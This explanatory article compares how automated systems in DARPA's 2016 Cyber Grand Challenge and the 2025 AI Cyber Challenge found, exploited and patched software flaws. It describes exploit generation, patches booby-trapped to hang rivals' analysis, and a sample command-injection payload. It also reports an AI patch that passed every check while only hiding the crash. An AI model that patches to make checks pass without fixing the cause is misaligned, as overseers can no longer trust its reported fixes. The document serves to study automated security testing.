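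Using real software made another kind of cheating possible. A planted flaw is in code that differs from the public version, so a system with its own copy of the original could find the altered lines without understanding them. For the semifinal, DARPA had dropped a rule against such comparisons because it had changed the projects' code and history enough to make many comparisons less useful. In the final, it threatened to disqualify teams that compared a challenge with their own copy or looked for the organisers' coding style. This mattered mainly for full scans, since systems were given the change in a delta scan.

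DARPA also prohibited models that amounted to a lookup table of projects and their flaws. Teams had to submit custom models for approval a week before the round and give the organisers everything needed to reproduce them, including the training data. These rules could not stop a commercial language model from recalling original code learned in training.

All seven finalists appear in the final ranking, so DARPA disqualified none of them.

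DARPA could ask the teams to vote on disputes that arose during a round, with the programme manager breaking a tie. The teams would have had 24 hours to review the question, twice as long as a full scan lasted, so a vote about a challenge in progress would usually have come too late to affect it.

### What the rehearsals caught and missed

In March 2016, the finalists connected to DARPA's real contest computers for trials against a fake opponent. They already knew the four programs and could prepare patches by hand, so the trials tested communication with the interface rather than the ability to find flaws. The trials also exposed mistakes by the organisers. DARPA's *Event FAQ* records that the interface had accepted badly formed filters and imposed a maximum on the reported performance figures instead of a minimum.

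DARPA's "sparring partner" was a closer imitation of the final. In the months beforehand, it connected to each team's machine at random times and started a game. All the teams shared one sparring partner, so a session usually lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds, which was half the minimum time that a single program stayed in play. Team Shellphish found the sessions immensely helpful for fixing interface problems, but too short to show what happened under a sustained load. Several machines showed signs of overload in the final.

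The semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge had no full rehearsal. lkmidas says that 42-b3yond-6ug's system failed completely on one or two of the five targets, partly because of build errors that the team had never tested for. The team made stability its priority for the final and collected more than 200 known flaws from over 80 projects for its own tests, although not all of them were usable.

The final's three unscored rounds grew in size. According to plans Trail of Bits listed in April 2025, the first had two delta scans, with 48 hours for each, and the second had 15 to 30 challenges of all types, with up to four at a time. Each of these two rounds had a budget of $20,000 for computing and $10,000 for language models.

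These rounds exposed many problems that a small test would have missed. In the first, 42-b3yond-6ug's fuzzers stopped halfway because they had collected so many inputs that compressing and unpacking them took too long. The component that sorted crashes could not keep up with the fuzzers. One change used a recent version of C that the team's analysis tool could not compile. In the second round, the team hit the AI companies' limits on how fast it could send queries, and its message system crashed under the load.

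The organisers were still changing their rules and software between rounds to fix these problems, and lkmidas writes that each change could take a day or two to accommodate.

The rehearsals also used different challenges from the scored round, so a problem specific to one project could go unnoticed. Wireshark had 47 compiled harnesses of about 20.9 GB each, nearly a terabyte in all. Zhang and colleagues think this probably overwhelmed two of the leading systems. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered, and Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge based on the Java library POI.

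### Why the 2025 logs often cannot explain a failure

In both contests, the organisers had a complete record of what the systems submitted. In 2025, they relied on telemetry (measurements and log messages that each system sent as it ran) to learn what happened inside the systems. DARPA required detailed records of language-model use to calculate spending, but only encouraged teams to send their general logs. Zhang and colleagues found that the teams had uploaded telemetry selectively.

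From the outside, a stuck system looked much like one that was searching and finding nothing. When Team Atlanta's system failed on the POI challenges, it sent only heartbeats, regular signals that it was still running.

The systems also ran many programs on many computers, so the cause of a failure could be far from its visible effect. Theori's telemetry from the third phase shows its system still using language models on challenges from the first phase. The system had apparently failed to clean up after those challenges, which may have worsened its trouble with Wireshark, but the records are not enough to confirm this. The cause of Lacrosse's failure is clearer only because the team investigated it and published its findings.

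When a system missed a flaw, the flaw may have been too hard for it, or the system may never have reached the point of looking for it. Zhang and colleagues had to run fuzzers and patching agents on the flaws to estimate which ones the finalists should have been able to handle. For future contests, they recommend recording the systems' intermediate results and decisions, and the state of the computers they run on. They also suggest that the organisers enter a simple system of their own for comparison.

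## Building a competing machine in 2016

A machine in the 2016 final had to find flaws in compiled programs, write proofs and patches for them, and decide when to use each, without human help. Shellphish's Mechanical Phish is the best documented of the seven because the team published its code and a long description of the machine. Team members Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) write in *Mechanical Phish* that they entered the qualifier with a prototype built in two and a half weeks. About a dozen people then produced the final version in just over three months. It had roughly 100,000 lines of code, of which 70,000 were angr, the team's open-source framework for analysing compiled programs.

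### Finding flaws with Driller

Driller, the part of Mechanical Phish that looked for flaws, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. The fuzzer was AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a free program that tracks which jumps between blocks of code each input causes and keeps any input that causes a new one. AFL is fast but gets stuck at checks that require a particular value. The symbolic execution engine, angr, could solve those checks but would have had too many paths to follow in a large program, so Driller used it only along paths that AFL had already found.

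The function `handle` from the first section, which accepts only messages starting with HDR7 and copies them into a 16-byte buffer, shows how the two work together. Suppose AFL starts with the message `hello`:

| Step | Tool | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AFL | Runs `hello`, which fails the check for HDR7 |
| 2 | AFL | Tries thousands of altered versions, which all fail in the same way |
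| 3 | angr | Follows `hello` as far as the check and solves for an input that passes it: `HDR7o` |
| 4 | AFL | Runs `HDR7o`, detects new code and keeps the input |
| 5 | AFL | Alters `HDR7o` in many ways, one of which makes it 40 bytes long and crashes the program |

In step 3, angr first fixes every byte of the input to its value in `hello`, so it follows the path that the real program took and has almost nothing to solve. At each branch, it checks whether any input has gone the other way. If none has, it lets the bytes vary again and passes the conditions to a solver. A trace that passes thirty branches therefore needs at most thirty calls to the solver.

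Team Shellphish also made the programs repeatable during fuzzing by replacing their random numbers with constants. Every run of a program was then identical until it first read input, so AFL could start each run from that point and skip the setup.

The recorded network traffic supplied good starting inputs because it included DARPA's functional tests, which used features deep inside the programs, and rivals' attacks, which might lead straight to a flaw. But each program had thousands of recordings, many of them repetitive. Xandra, the machine that GrammaTech built with the University of Virginia, used one copy of AFL to filter them and pass on only those that reached new code.

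Some recordings failed when replayed. In an example from GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, a program gives each user a random code and requires it at login, so a replay that sends the old code gets an error. Xandra looked for strings that appeared in both the recorded input and the recorded output but not in the new output, then tried replacing them with strings from the new output until the session got further.

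Team Shellphish says that every finalist used AFL, although GrammaTech was sure of only three besides itself. ForAllSecure, whose founders were known for their work on symbolic execution, also combined it with fuzzing. Its chief executive, Brumley (2018), reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. These figures understate the value of symbolic execution, because it often reached a promising part of the program from which the fuzzer then found the bug.

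### From a crash to a proof

To turn a crash into a proof, Mechanical Phish had to determine which registers and parts of memory the input controlled when the program crashed, but not how the flaw worked.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reads a name into a 20-byte buffer. AFL soon produces a name that is too long and crashes the program. Rex, a tool built on angr, then traces the same input, treating its bytes as unknowns. It finds that the address where the processor will continue is bytes 21 to 24 of the name. Rex then works through a list of ways to exploit that kind of control.

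A Type 1 proof had to put two numbers in the right places, but the referee revealed the numbers only when the attack began. The team therefore included a small solver in every proof to compute the right input during the attack.

A second tool made Type 1 proofs more crudely, by changing the input one byte at a time and watching which registers changed. It failed if the program did anything complicated with the input, such as multiplying it. But it was much faster than Rex, and it still worked if angr had a bug.

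Some crashes were useful for Type 2 proofs, which leaked four bytes of the secret page, because the program crashed while reading from an address that the input controlled. Rex could point that address at the secret page and check whether the program printed the bytes it read.

Other leaks caused no crash. To find these, a tool called Colorguard reran AFL's more interesting inputs, treating only the secret page as unknown. If a solver could work out four adjacent secret bytes from the program's output, Colorguard wrote a proof that did the same calculation. Searching the output for the secret bytes themselves would have missed many leaks, because the challenge authors often disguised the bytes, for example by combining them with other values.

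At this stage the machine also had to handle the random numbers it had removed for fuzzing. A program might continue only if the user multiplied 6,329 by 4,291 and entered 27,157,739. The numbers would be different in the contest, so the proof had to read them and calculate the answer.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call their approach a "bag of techniques" and think it was one reason they did not exploit more programs. A human attacker often starts by using other features of a program to arrange its memory so that the flaw becomes useful. Mechanical Phish could not plan these preparations, so it depended on AFL's input happening to include them.

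The other machines seem to have had similar limits. In the message that Auto reproduced, the challenge author Chris Eagle wrote that most of the flaws the machines found were stack overflows, as in the example above. He counted only one legitimate proof that corrupted the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. Attacks on the heap usually need more preparation, and each challenge managed its heap with code that the machines had never seen.

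### Patching without source code

Adding code to a compiled program is harder than adding a line to source code, because an extra instruction moves everything after it and leaves jumps and stored addresses pointing to the wrong places. Mechanical Phish had two ways to avoid this.

The simpler one was a detour, in which the machine overwrote an instruction with a jump to new code at the end of the file. The new code performed the check, carried out the replaced instruction, and jumped back. Detours rarely broke a program but made it larger and slower.

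The other method was to convert the whole program back into assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions, with labels in place of addresses. The machine could then add or remove instructions freely and let an ordinary assembler calculate the new addresses. But an address in a compiled program looks like any other number, so the tool can mistake a number for an address and wrongly change it. The method worked on almost all of DARPA's programs, but Shoshitaishvili and colleagues did not expect it to work well on large, real-world programs.

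Leading rewriting tools of the time kept a full copy of the original code in the patched file, which at least doubled the file's size, but DARPA allowed only 20% growth without penalty. *Zipr* describes how Xandra's rewriting tool of the same name avoided keeping this copy, which left room for defences.

### General hardening and targeted patches

Most of what Mechanical Phish added was general hardening, meaning defences that work without any knowledge of the flaw. One of them disguised return addresses by combining them with a random number, using the XOR operation, which undoes itself when repeated:

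```
on entering a function:   stored address = return address XOR secret
on leaving it:            return address = stored address XOR secret
```

If an overflow replaces the stored address with A, the program continues at A XOR secret. The attacker doesn't know the secret, so they cannot choose the destination.

To save time, the machine skipped functions that did not use a buffer on the stack. It also skipped any function that more than five others called, on the assumption that these were standard utilities and unlikely to contain bugs.

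Another defence stopped programs from sending four consecutive bytes of the secret page, even if they sent the bytes one at a time. It compared the output with the page directly, so it would presumably have missed the disguised leaks that Colorguard was built to find.

The machine then removed inefficient code to offset the slowdown from its defences. The challenge authors had compiled most programs without optimisation, so the hardened versions were often as fast as the originals after this step.

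Xandra protected return addresses differently. According to Davidson's slides in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, it put a one-byte marker after each function call, and a function could return only to a place with a marker. It also cleared the highest bit of the return address. In DECREE the stack started at 0xbaaaaffc, which this step turned into 0x3aaaaffc, so an attacker could no longer return into a buffer on the stack. Xandra left out the check where it could prove that a jump was safe.

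This defence was loose because an attacker could still return to any marked place. But Davidson, who led the Virginia team, reports that rivals got past Xandra's defences only once, on one program for one round.

The three machines differed more over targeted patches, which repair a particular flaw. Xandra and Mayhem both added checks where they had found a crash. Shellphish had planned to do the same but was short of people, and feared that replacing a program repeatedly would keep it offline for too many rounds.

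Mayhem also tested its patches more carefully. As soon as it received a program, it generated its own functional tests and replayed them on each candidate patch to compare behaviour and speed. Mechanical Phish checked only that a patched program did not crash on a few short inputs, such as the letter B. In trials on older programs, fewer than 2% of its patches had caused serious trouble, but in the final it had to withdraw 17 of 78.

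Later research has improved on these repairs. *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation* (2022) presents a method that turns parts of a compiled program back into source code so that source-code repair tools can work on them. Two such tools together fixed 85 of 148 flaws, including 20 that the 2016 winner failed to patch. They also produced code that a person could read and correct.

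### Surviving ten hours alone

Shellphish divided Mechanical Phish into small components and ran them across its 64 computers under Kubernetes, which starts programs on computers with spare capacity and restarts them if they fail. A scheduler gave every job a priority and stopped less important jobs to make room for urgent ones.

The components exchanged information only through a shared database and stored nothing themselves, so any of them could crash and restart on another computer without losing much. This made the database the weak point, so the team kept five copies on different computers, with a monitor that would switch to another copy if the main one failed. In tests, the machine kept attacking and patching with up to two-thirds of its computers down.

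The team had learned how much depended on the database when it was offline at the start of one of DARPA's unannounced practice games. They started the components by hand and kept the records on paper.

Spare computers don't protect against bugs in the code. A check accidentally left in the code stopped Mechanical Phish from writing proofs for any challenge with several programs. About halfway through the final, Mayhem stopped submitting anything, though its rack was still drawing plenty of power.

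Xandra had a similar design, in which computers took jobs from a common pool. It devoted 80% of its resources to attack, 10% to defence and 10% to management. It drew less power than any other finalist, according to *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser, 2018). Mayhem could shift computers towards programs in which it kept finding new bugs.

### When to install a patch

Every patch took the program offline for a round, so Team Shellphish considered patching a program only after a rival had exploited it. The team judged this the best policy in theory but too difficult in practice, because a crash did not necessarily mean a successful attack and replaying the traffic was unreliable.

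The team next considered patching a program only after Mechanical Phish had broken it, assuming that rivals had similar abilities. It eventually chose to patch almost everything right away. The machine installed a patch in the second round of a program's life unless it had an attack ready, in which case it waited one more round so that the attack could run first. If a patch scored badly, the machine permanently restored the original program.

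The team made this choice because it guessed that rivals would exploit about 70% of the programs. The guess had some basis, since machines had crashed that share in the qualifier and the team had been exploiting about 70% of DARPA's sample programs in practice. But the final required much more than a crash, and the actual share exploited was 24%.

Mayhem's developers tried to predict attacks. In Vamosi's podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, the team's leader, Alex Rebert, explains that if Mayhem found a bug within seconds, the team assumed others would find it too, so Mayhem patched the program. Mayhem also used DARPA's crash reports. Brumley adds that if a patch reduced performance by more than 5%, it could be better to keep the flawed original unless an attack seemed likely.

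Rebert's team expected some rivals to patch after any crash. Hoping to make them waste a round, the team had Mayhem send inputs that crashed their programs without exploiting them. The trick could not have worked on Mechanical Phish, which patched whether or not its programs crashed.

Davidson estimated how many points each machine gained or lost through its defence, apparently in comparison with leaving the original programs in place:

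| Machine | Programs never exploited | Exploited programs | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |

Xandra's losses on programs that nobody exploited suggest that it too patched widely, but it gained more on the others than it lost. Mayhem patched only ten programs, partly because it could not patch anything after it broke down.

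Team Shellphish calculated what its own machine would have scored under other strategies:

| Strategy | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Attack and patch almost everything (what it did) | 254,452 |
| Do nothing | 255,678 |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 |
| Attack, then patch the same program | 271,506 |

By this calculation, the team scored 12,613 fewer points than it would have if it had never patched, which is close to Davidson's estimate. The last strategy would have beaten Mayhem's winning score of 270,042.

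That margin of 1,464 points assumes that Mayhem's score would have stayed the same. But Mayhem would have earned up to 33 points each time it broke a program that Mechanical Phish had not yet patched. It would have needed at least 44 more of these successes to stay ahead, and in the whole final it had 187 against all six rivals, an average of about 31 per rival. Shellphish would probably still have won, though not by much.

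### Why rivals' patches were dangerous to study

Mechanical Phish analyzed its rivals' patched programs only briefly, to adjust its attacks if a rival had merely moved things around in memory.

Shellphish had reason to be careful, because it had booby-trapped its own patches. Researchers commonly ran DECREE programs in QEMU, software that imitates a processor. The team had found that QEMU froze when a program took the square root of a certain kind of malformed number, so it added this calculation to its patched programs. The patched programs ran normally on DARPA's computers but would have hung a rival's analysis in QEMU. They also contained code that multiplied the paths symbolic execution had to explore, and fake flaws to attract useless attacks. DARPA's live display of the final froze on some of these programs.

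A machine that analysed a rival's patched program risked setting off a trap and losing computers it needed for other work. The original program was safe to analyse and usually had the same flaw. Team Shellphish knew of no rival that had studied the patched programs in depth, but Davidson's diagram of Xandra shows rivals' patched programs going into its fuzzers along with the originals. Xandra kept trusted and untrusted work on separate computers, which would have limited the damage from a trap.

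All these methods predate language models that could write useful code, but the main tools remained in use after the contest. Volunteers developed AFL into AFL++, ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a fuzz-testing product, and angr became a widely used research framework.

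## Building a competing system with language models in 2025

The 2016 systems found flaws by combining a fuzzer with symbolic execution. All seven finalists in 2025 still ran fuzzers, but Zhang and colleagues, who examined the code of every system, list symbolic execution for only one, Team Atlanta's Atlantis. Language models had largely replaced symbolic execution for getting inputs past the checks that stop a fuzzer, and they also wrote the patches.

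Most teams used the models as agents. An agent is a program that gives a language model a task and some tools, such as code search or a debugger. It runs the tool the model selects, returns the result, and repeats this until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

A team could use language models to help a fuzzer find an input that proved a flaw, or have agents look for the flaw and write the input themselves. Five systems did both in some form, while BugBuster and Lacrosse relied on fuzzing for their proofs.

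### Helping a fuzzer

A fuzzer alters example inputs, called seeds, and good seeds help it reach code much deeper in a program. Five teams collected seeds in advance. Team Atlanta took them from more than 400 open-source projects and sorted them into 90 categories, such as SQL queries and HTML documents. According to *ATLANTIS*, a model read each new harness and chose the categories that suited it.

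In every system except FuzzingBrain, models also wrote new seeds. At the start of a scan, they worked out the input format from the harness. In some systems, they helped again when the fuzzer got stuck. When a fuzzer had found nothing new for two minutes, one component of Atlantis sent a model a recent input, the functions it had reached, and the values of variables in the deepest function, with a request for variations on the input that might get further.

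Most teams had the model write a Python script that generates inputs, rather than write the inputs directly. The script can run thousands of times with different random numbers at no extra cost in model fees.

Models also wrote dictionaries, which are lists of strings for a fuzzer to insert into its inputs. Atlantis used GPT-4o to write a separate dictionary for each function, and applied it only to inputs that reached that function. To find the values that a function compares its input with, Atlantis queried the model several times and kept only the strings that appeared in every answer. In the team's example, a function that handles web headers, "Host" and "User-Agent" appear in every answer, but "Referer" is dropped because the model made it up in only some of them.

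A dictionary is not enough when parts of an input have to agree with each other. For such formats, a model wrote a description in Testlang, a notation that Team Atlanta based on JSON. In simplified form, this one describes a four-byte number followed by a text of that length:

```json
{ "name": "Lookup",
  "fields": [
    { "name": "table_size", "kind": "int", "byte_size": 4 },
    { "name": "table", "kind": "string", "len": "table_size" }
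  ] }
```

With this description, Atlantis could lengthen the text and update the number to match. A random change to either would often make the program reject the input. The model also had to predict which lines of the program its inputs would reach, so the system could check whether the model had the format right.

A fuzzer may fail to detect that it is getting closer to its goal. In the crackaddr challenge, for example, AFL++ did not register one more correct letter of a command as progress. Shellphish's system, Artiphishell, was the only finalist that had language models mark places in the program where the fuzzer should count a change in a value as progress.

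Atlantis and BugBuster also steered some of their fuzzers towards chosen lines of code. In Team Atlanta's own tests, its steered fuzzer was faster than AFL++ on seven of 11 practice targets. But in the delta scans of the final, every flaw that either system found was also found by at least one system without steering.

### Agents that write the proof

An agent first has to decide where to look. In a delta scan, the change narrows the search. A full scan can cover millions of lines, far more than a model could read at once. FuzzingBrain, the system built by Sheng, Xu and colleagues, first listed the functions a harness could reach and then had models rank them by how likely they were to contain a flaw (*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, 2025). Other systems added warnings from static-analysis tools and lists of risky operations, such as starting another program.

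Models flag a lot of harmless code, so the teams needed a filter. RoboDuck, Theori's system, used the probability that the model assigned to its own answer as a measure of confidence, which needed little extra compute. Artiphishell and Lacrosse took weighted votes from several tools or models. Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, skipped this stage and left the judgement to the agent writing the proof.

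In its simplest strategy, FuzzingBrain gives a model the code change and the harness, tells it that the change introduces a vulnerability, and asks for a Python script that creates a file to trigger the vulnerability. The system runs the script and gives the file to the harness. If nothing crashes, the system sends the model the harness's output and a summary of the code that ran, and the model tries again. By default, each model gets five tries before the system moves on to the next of its five models.

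The prompt was sometimes wrong, because several changes in the final contained no known flaw. A model could use all its tries on one of these changes, but that wasted only money and time.

Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell split the work into two stages. One agent looked for an input that reached the suspicious line, then another altered that input until it triggered the flaw. This suited the Java flaws, because in many of them the program performs a dangerous operation on an outsider's data. For example, a valid archive may be enough to reach a line that writes a file, but exploiting that line requires a path that leads out of the permitted folder and passes the program's checks.

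### A flaw behind a gzip header

*ATLANTIS* follows this process for a flaw in the third rehearsal. The organisers had planted it in the part of Commons Compress that reads gzip files. A gzip file begins with a header that can contain the original file's name and date. In simplified form, the code does this:

```java
if (in.read() != 0x1f || in.read() != 0x8b)
    throw new IOException();             // not a gzip file
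/* ... read the flags and the date ... */
if ((flags & FNAME) != 0)
    fname = readName();
if (modTime == 1731695077L && fname != null)
    new ProcessBuilder(fname).start();   // runs the name as a command
```

The number is a time on 15 November 2024, written as seconds since the start of 1970. If a file has exactly that timestamp, the program runs the file's name as a command.

Before asking for a proof, Atlantis marked the dangerous line and the conditions on the way to it. It then gave the marked code to Claude Sonnet 4 and asked for a Python function that returns the input. A working answer can be very short:

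```python
import struct

def create_payload() -> bytes:
    return (b"\x1f\x8b"                      # a gzip file
            + b"\x08\x08"                    # usual compression, has a name
            + struct.pack("<I", 1731695077)  # the date, in four bytes
            + b"\x00\x02"                    # settings that don't matter
            + b"jazze\x00")                  # the name
```

The name is "jazze" because Jazzer, the Java fuzzer, reports a command injection when a program tries to start a command called that.

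The team's report includes a failed attempt in which everything was right except the date, which fell in October 2004. Atlantis ran the input, marked in the source code which conditions the input had reached, and returned the result to the model. The checks on the first two bytes and the name were marked, but the comparison with the date was not, which showed that the date needed correcting.

Older tools could have handled each of these steps. A fuzzer seeded with valid gzip files would pass the first check, and symbolic execution could solve for the date. The model needed neither, because it could read all the conditions together and write a header that satisfied them.

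A language model's advantage is clearer with a backdoor that the organisers put into Jenkins for the semifinal. The backdoor opens if a web request has a header called x-evil-backdoor and the SHA-256 hash of its value equals the hash of "breakin the law". A nearly correct phrase produces a hash no closer to the target than a random phrase does, so a fuzzer gets no feedback to guide it. A solver cannot work out the phrase from its hash either. But the phrase is in the source code, so a model can copy it. A fuzzer could do the same only if the phrase were in its dictionary.

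Some flaws in the final could be reached only by input that passed through compression, URL encoding or Unicode conversion. A random change to compressed data usually corrupts it, but a script can build the malicious content first and then compress it. Models still failed when an input had to pass through several such steps in a row, as in the two curl challenges that no finalist solved.

### Joining the two routes

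The five systems with proof-writing agents also passed the agents' inputs to their fuzzers, including inputs that failed. For example, an input that reaches the right function but has the wrong length is still a good seed. FuzzingBrain put these inputs in a folder shared by its fuzzers and deleted anything older than ten minutes to stop the folder from filling up.

The fuzzers in Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also passed information to their agents, including which code no input had reached yet. When a fuzzer's input reached a suspicious line without triggering the flaw, an agent could start from that input and try to trigger it.

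Teams disagreed about which route mattered more, and the evidence is mixed. In the rehearsals, FuzzingBrain's models found nearly all its proofs, and its fuzzer found only one or two. But the team used only the basic fuzzer, and Sheng and colleagues think the team probably missed flaws as a result. BugBuster, which used models for little more than seeds, earned more points for proofs in the final than any system except Atlantis.

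Every system also tried to avoid proving the same flaw twice, usually by comparing where the program had crashed. FuzzingBrain treated two crashes at the same line as one flaw. If the lines differed, it asked three models whether the crashes had the same cause and accepted the answer that at least two gave. Systems that used cruder comparisons lost points. One that grouped crashes by function mistook the five planted errors in shadowsocks-libev, which are all in one function, for a single flaw.

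### The patching loop

With a proof in hand, all seven systems worked through much the same steps:

1. Find the cause of the crash.
2. Write a fix.
3. Build the patched program.
4. Rerun the proofs.
5. Run the project's own tests.
6. Remove duplicates.
7. Submit.

If a fix failed at steps 3 to 5, the system gave the error to the model and asked for another.

Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell had a separate component for the first step, because a program can crash far from the mistake. In the Wireshark telnet flaw, for example, the program crashes while copying text, but the mistake is in the code that released the memory earlier. Three of the systems also compared several proofs of the same flaw.

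For the second step, FuzzingBrain had the model rewrite a whole function and used the version-control program Git to compute the changes, so the model did not have to produce the line numbers that a patch file needs.

Rebuilding a large program for every attempted patch takes minutes. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes the patching part of Atlantis, reports that reusing earlier results cut build times by 55% across the C projects tested. FuzzingBrain ran 20 to 30 patching processes at once on a single computer.

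Since the organisers would test each patch against every team's proofs of vulnerability, most systems tested their patches against several of their own proofs before submitting. Atlantis, RoboDuck and BugBuster used every proof they had; Buttercup, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell limited the number; and Lacrosse used only one. Only BugBuster skipped the project's tests.

Some patches passed every check but only hid the crash. Atlantis wrote this one for a program that failed on certain JSON data:

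```java
try {
    return gson.fromJson(new String(serializedJson), Data.class);
} catch (ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException e) {
    return null;
}
```

The error inside `fromJson` remains. Atlantis did much better with a real flaw in PDFBox. The pages of a PDF form a tree, and a page can inherit settings from the node above it. If a malicious file makes a node its own ancestor, the search for a setting never ends. Atlantis's patch records which nodes the program has visited and stops the search when it reaches one again. PDFBox's maintainers later adopted a patch that differed from Atlantis's only by a blank line, although Kim and colleagues could not tell whether it came from their system.

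Artiphishell fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to catch bad patches. Atlantis and Artiphishell also used a language model to check whether a patch addressed the cause of the bug.

Removing duplicates was harder for patches than for proofs, because two different patches can fix the same flaw. Before writing a patch for a new crash, Atlantis tried all its existing patches. If one of them stopped the crash, the system treated the new crash and the one already patched as having the same cause, and did not write a second patch. If a new patch also stopped the crashes that an earlier patch had fixed, it replaced the earlier one.

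The assumption is reasonable for a precise patch but can fail for a broad one. A patch that catches every error would stop many unrelated crashes, so it would score better on this test.

Atlantis and Buttercup submitted a patch as soon as it passed, while BugBuster picked and submitted its patches once an hour. Artiphishell waited at least an hour so that it could choose the patches that stopped the most proofs. In a delta scan, this wait reduced its score by half a point per patch.

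### Patching without a proof

Some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. The final's rules allowed a system to patch these flaws without first triggering them, and RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse did so. A language model picked the most suspicious functions and rewrote them.

The system then had no crash on which to test the patch, and a wrong guess lowered its accuracy. All three teams therefore held these patches back, in case a proof turned up and made a tested patch possible. Waiting cost points:

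| System | When it submitted | Most a patch could earn in a delta scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboDuck | After at least 45 minutes, if its tested patches were succeeding | 5.63 |
| FuzzingBrain | Halfway through | 4.50 |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | 3.25 |

FuzzingBrain also limited itself to three such patches per challenge. It ran a fuzzer on each patched program and discarded the patch if anything crashed. Sheng and colleagues say this check lasted 60 seconds, while Zhang and colleagues found 25 seconds in the submitted code. Either way, the check was weak, because the fuzzer had normally already spent hours on the original program without a crash. Another minute without one was almost no evidence that the patch had worked. The check could only catch a patch that introduced a new and obvious error.

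Team Atlanta chose not to submit patches without proofs. It accepted losing some points on flaws it could not trigger to keep its patches precise.

### Seven designs and the reasons for them

The systems combined these methods differently:

| System | Models write seeds | Agents write proofs | Patches without proof | Who writes the patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantis | Yes | Yes | No | Eight different agents |
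| Buttercup | Yes | Yes | No | Four agents, one for each stage |
| RoboDuck | Yes | Yes | Yes | An agent that can consult others |
| FuzzingBrain | No | Yes | Yes | One design in 13 variants |
| Artiphishell | Yes | Yes | No | Two different patchers |
| BugBuster | Yes | No | No | One agent with 16 settings |
| Lacrosse | Yes | No | Yes | One workflow, cheaper models first |

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, included any method that found something the others missed. This variety also protected against breakdowns. The team's own fuzzer for C was fast but fragile, so if it failed more than ten times in 20 minutes, Atlantis switched to AFL++. If AFL++ also failed, Atlantis switched to libFuzzer, the slowest and most stable of the three.

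The patching agents worked in parallel groups, and the system accepted the first valid patch. This rule removed the need for a central judge, which might have failed. But it favoured fast agents over careful ones, so the team ran its most trusted agents first within each group. The groups also used models from different companies so that one company's limit on requests would not stop them all.

Kim and colleagues tested five of these agents on 92 of the contest's flaws, with five attempts each. The best two agents each produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 84 flaws, and all five together managed 87. Using different agents therefore added little to what one good agent could repair in repeated attempts. A stronger reason to use several is reliability. In the final, one agent failed because a code-navigation tool did not start, but the others kept working.

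Trail of Bits took almost the opposite approach with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used a model only where ordinary tools were not enough. In patching, one agent finds the cause of the bug, the next chooses a strategy, the third writes the fix and the last studies any failure. The company believed mid-priced models could handle such small tasks, and avoided expensive reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The saving was modest. Buttercup sent its models about three times as much text as Atlantis did, and only Atlantis had a larger model bill.

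Theori gave its agents more freedom. It built RoboDuck around a list of suspected flaws, and the agents filtered the list, tried to prove each one, patched it and compared it with incoming SARIF reports. In delta scans, two agents read the change in parallel, one with only the files that the compiler used and the other with everything. The shared list makes it easy to bundle a proof with its patch, but a false suspicion can also lead to a useless patch.

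FuzzingBrain came from one of the smallest teams, which kept the architecture simple and varied the instructions to the models. It had 23 strategies, 10 for proving vulnerabilities and 13 for patching them, each a separate Python program. Some patching strategies let the model choose which functions to rewrite, while others targeted every function in the change. One strategy showed the model sample patches for similar flaws.

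Language models wrote more than 90% of FuzzingBrain's code. This made the system quick to build, but the team found it hard to debug code it had not written. In the final, a missing parameter in one function call silently disabled the test of patches against known proofs.

Artiphishell used the broadest range of techniques, with 53 components and a platform built to run them. One of its patchers was an agent that could freely explore the code, while the other used program analysis to prepare a single request to a model. The BugBuster team preferred simple, stable tools and simplified the research methods it adopted. Lacrosse used a task distributor written in Lisp, an old AI programming language, and used more expensive models only when cheaper ones failed.

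### Judging SARIF reports

Atlantis and Buttercup called a SARIF report correct only if one of their proofs crashed the program at the place the report named. They never called a report incorrect, since failing to find a proof does not show that the code is safe. They therefore could not score points on the five false reports. A false report could also match a proof, and Atlantis wrongly accepted two of the five.

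FuzzingBrain also looked for a matching proof, but without one it could query three models and submit "correct" if most of them agreed.

Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse first used a language model to judge each report and accepted its verdict, whether positive or negative. BugBuster looked for a matching proof only if the verdict was inconclusive. The three systems could therefore judge all 13 reports, though often based only on the model's analysis of the code.

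RoboDuck compared each report with its list of suspected flaws. If nothing on the list matched, it marked the report "incorrect", and it changed the verdict if new evidence appeared. The change counted as one inaccurate submission, which was a small penalty.

Teams could earn at most one point per report, so none had much to gain from this task. Team Atlanta set aside only 1% of its model budget for it. A true report was more useful as a lead for the agents looking for a proof than as a source of points.

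### The models

About 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. For its proof-writing agents, Team Atlanta chose Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4, which had done slightly better in the team's tests but cost five times as much. Other parts of the team's system, Atlantis, used OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Buttercup ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. FuzzingBrain ran on Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

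Two teams also trained open models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. Its model was a version of Meta's Llama trained to choose which code a patching agent should read. According to Zhang and colleagues, most teams considered careful prompts for commercial models cheaper and more predictable than training.

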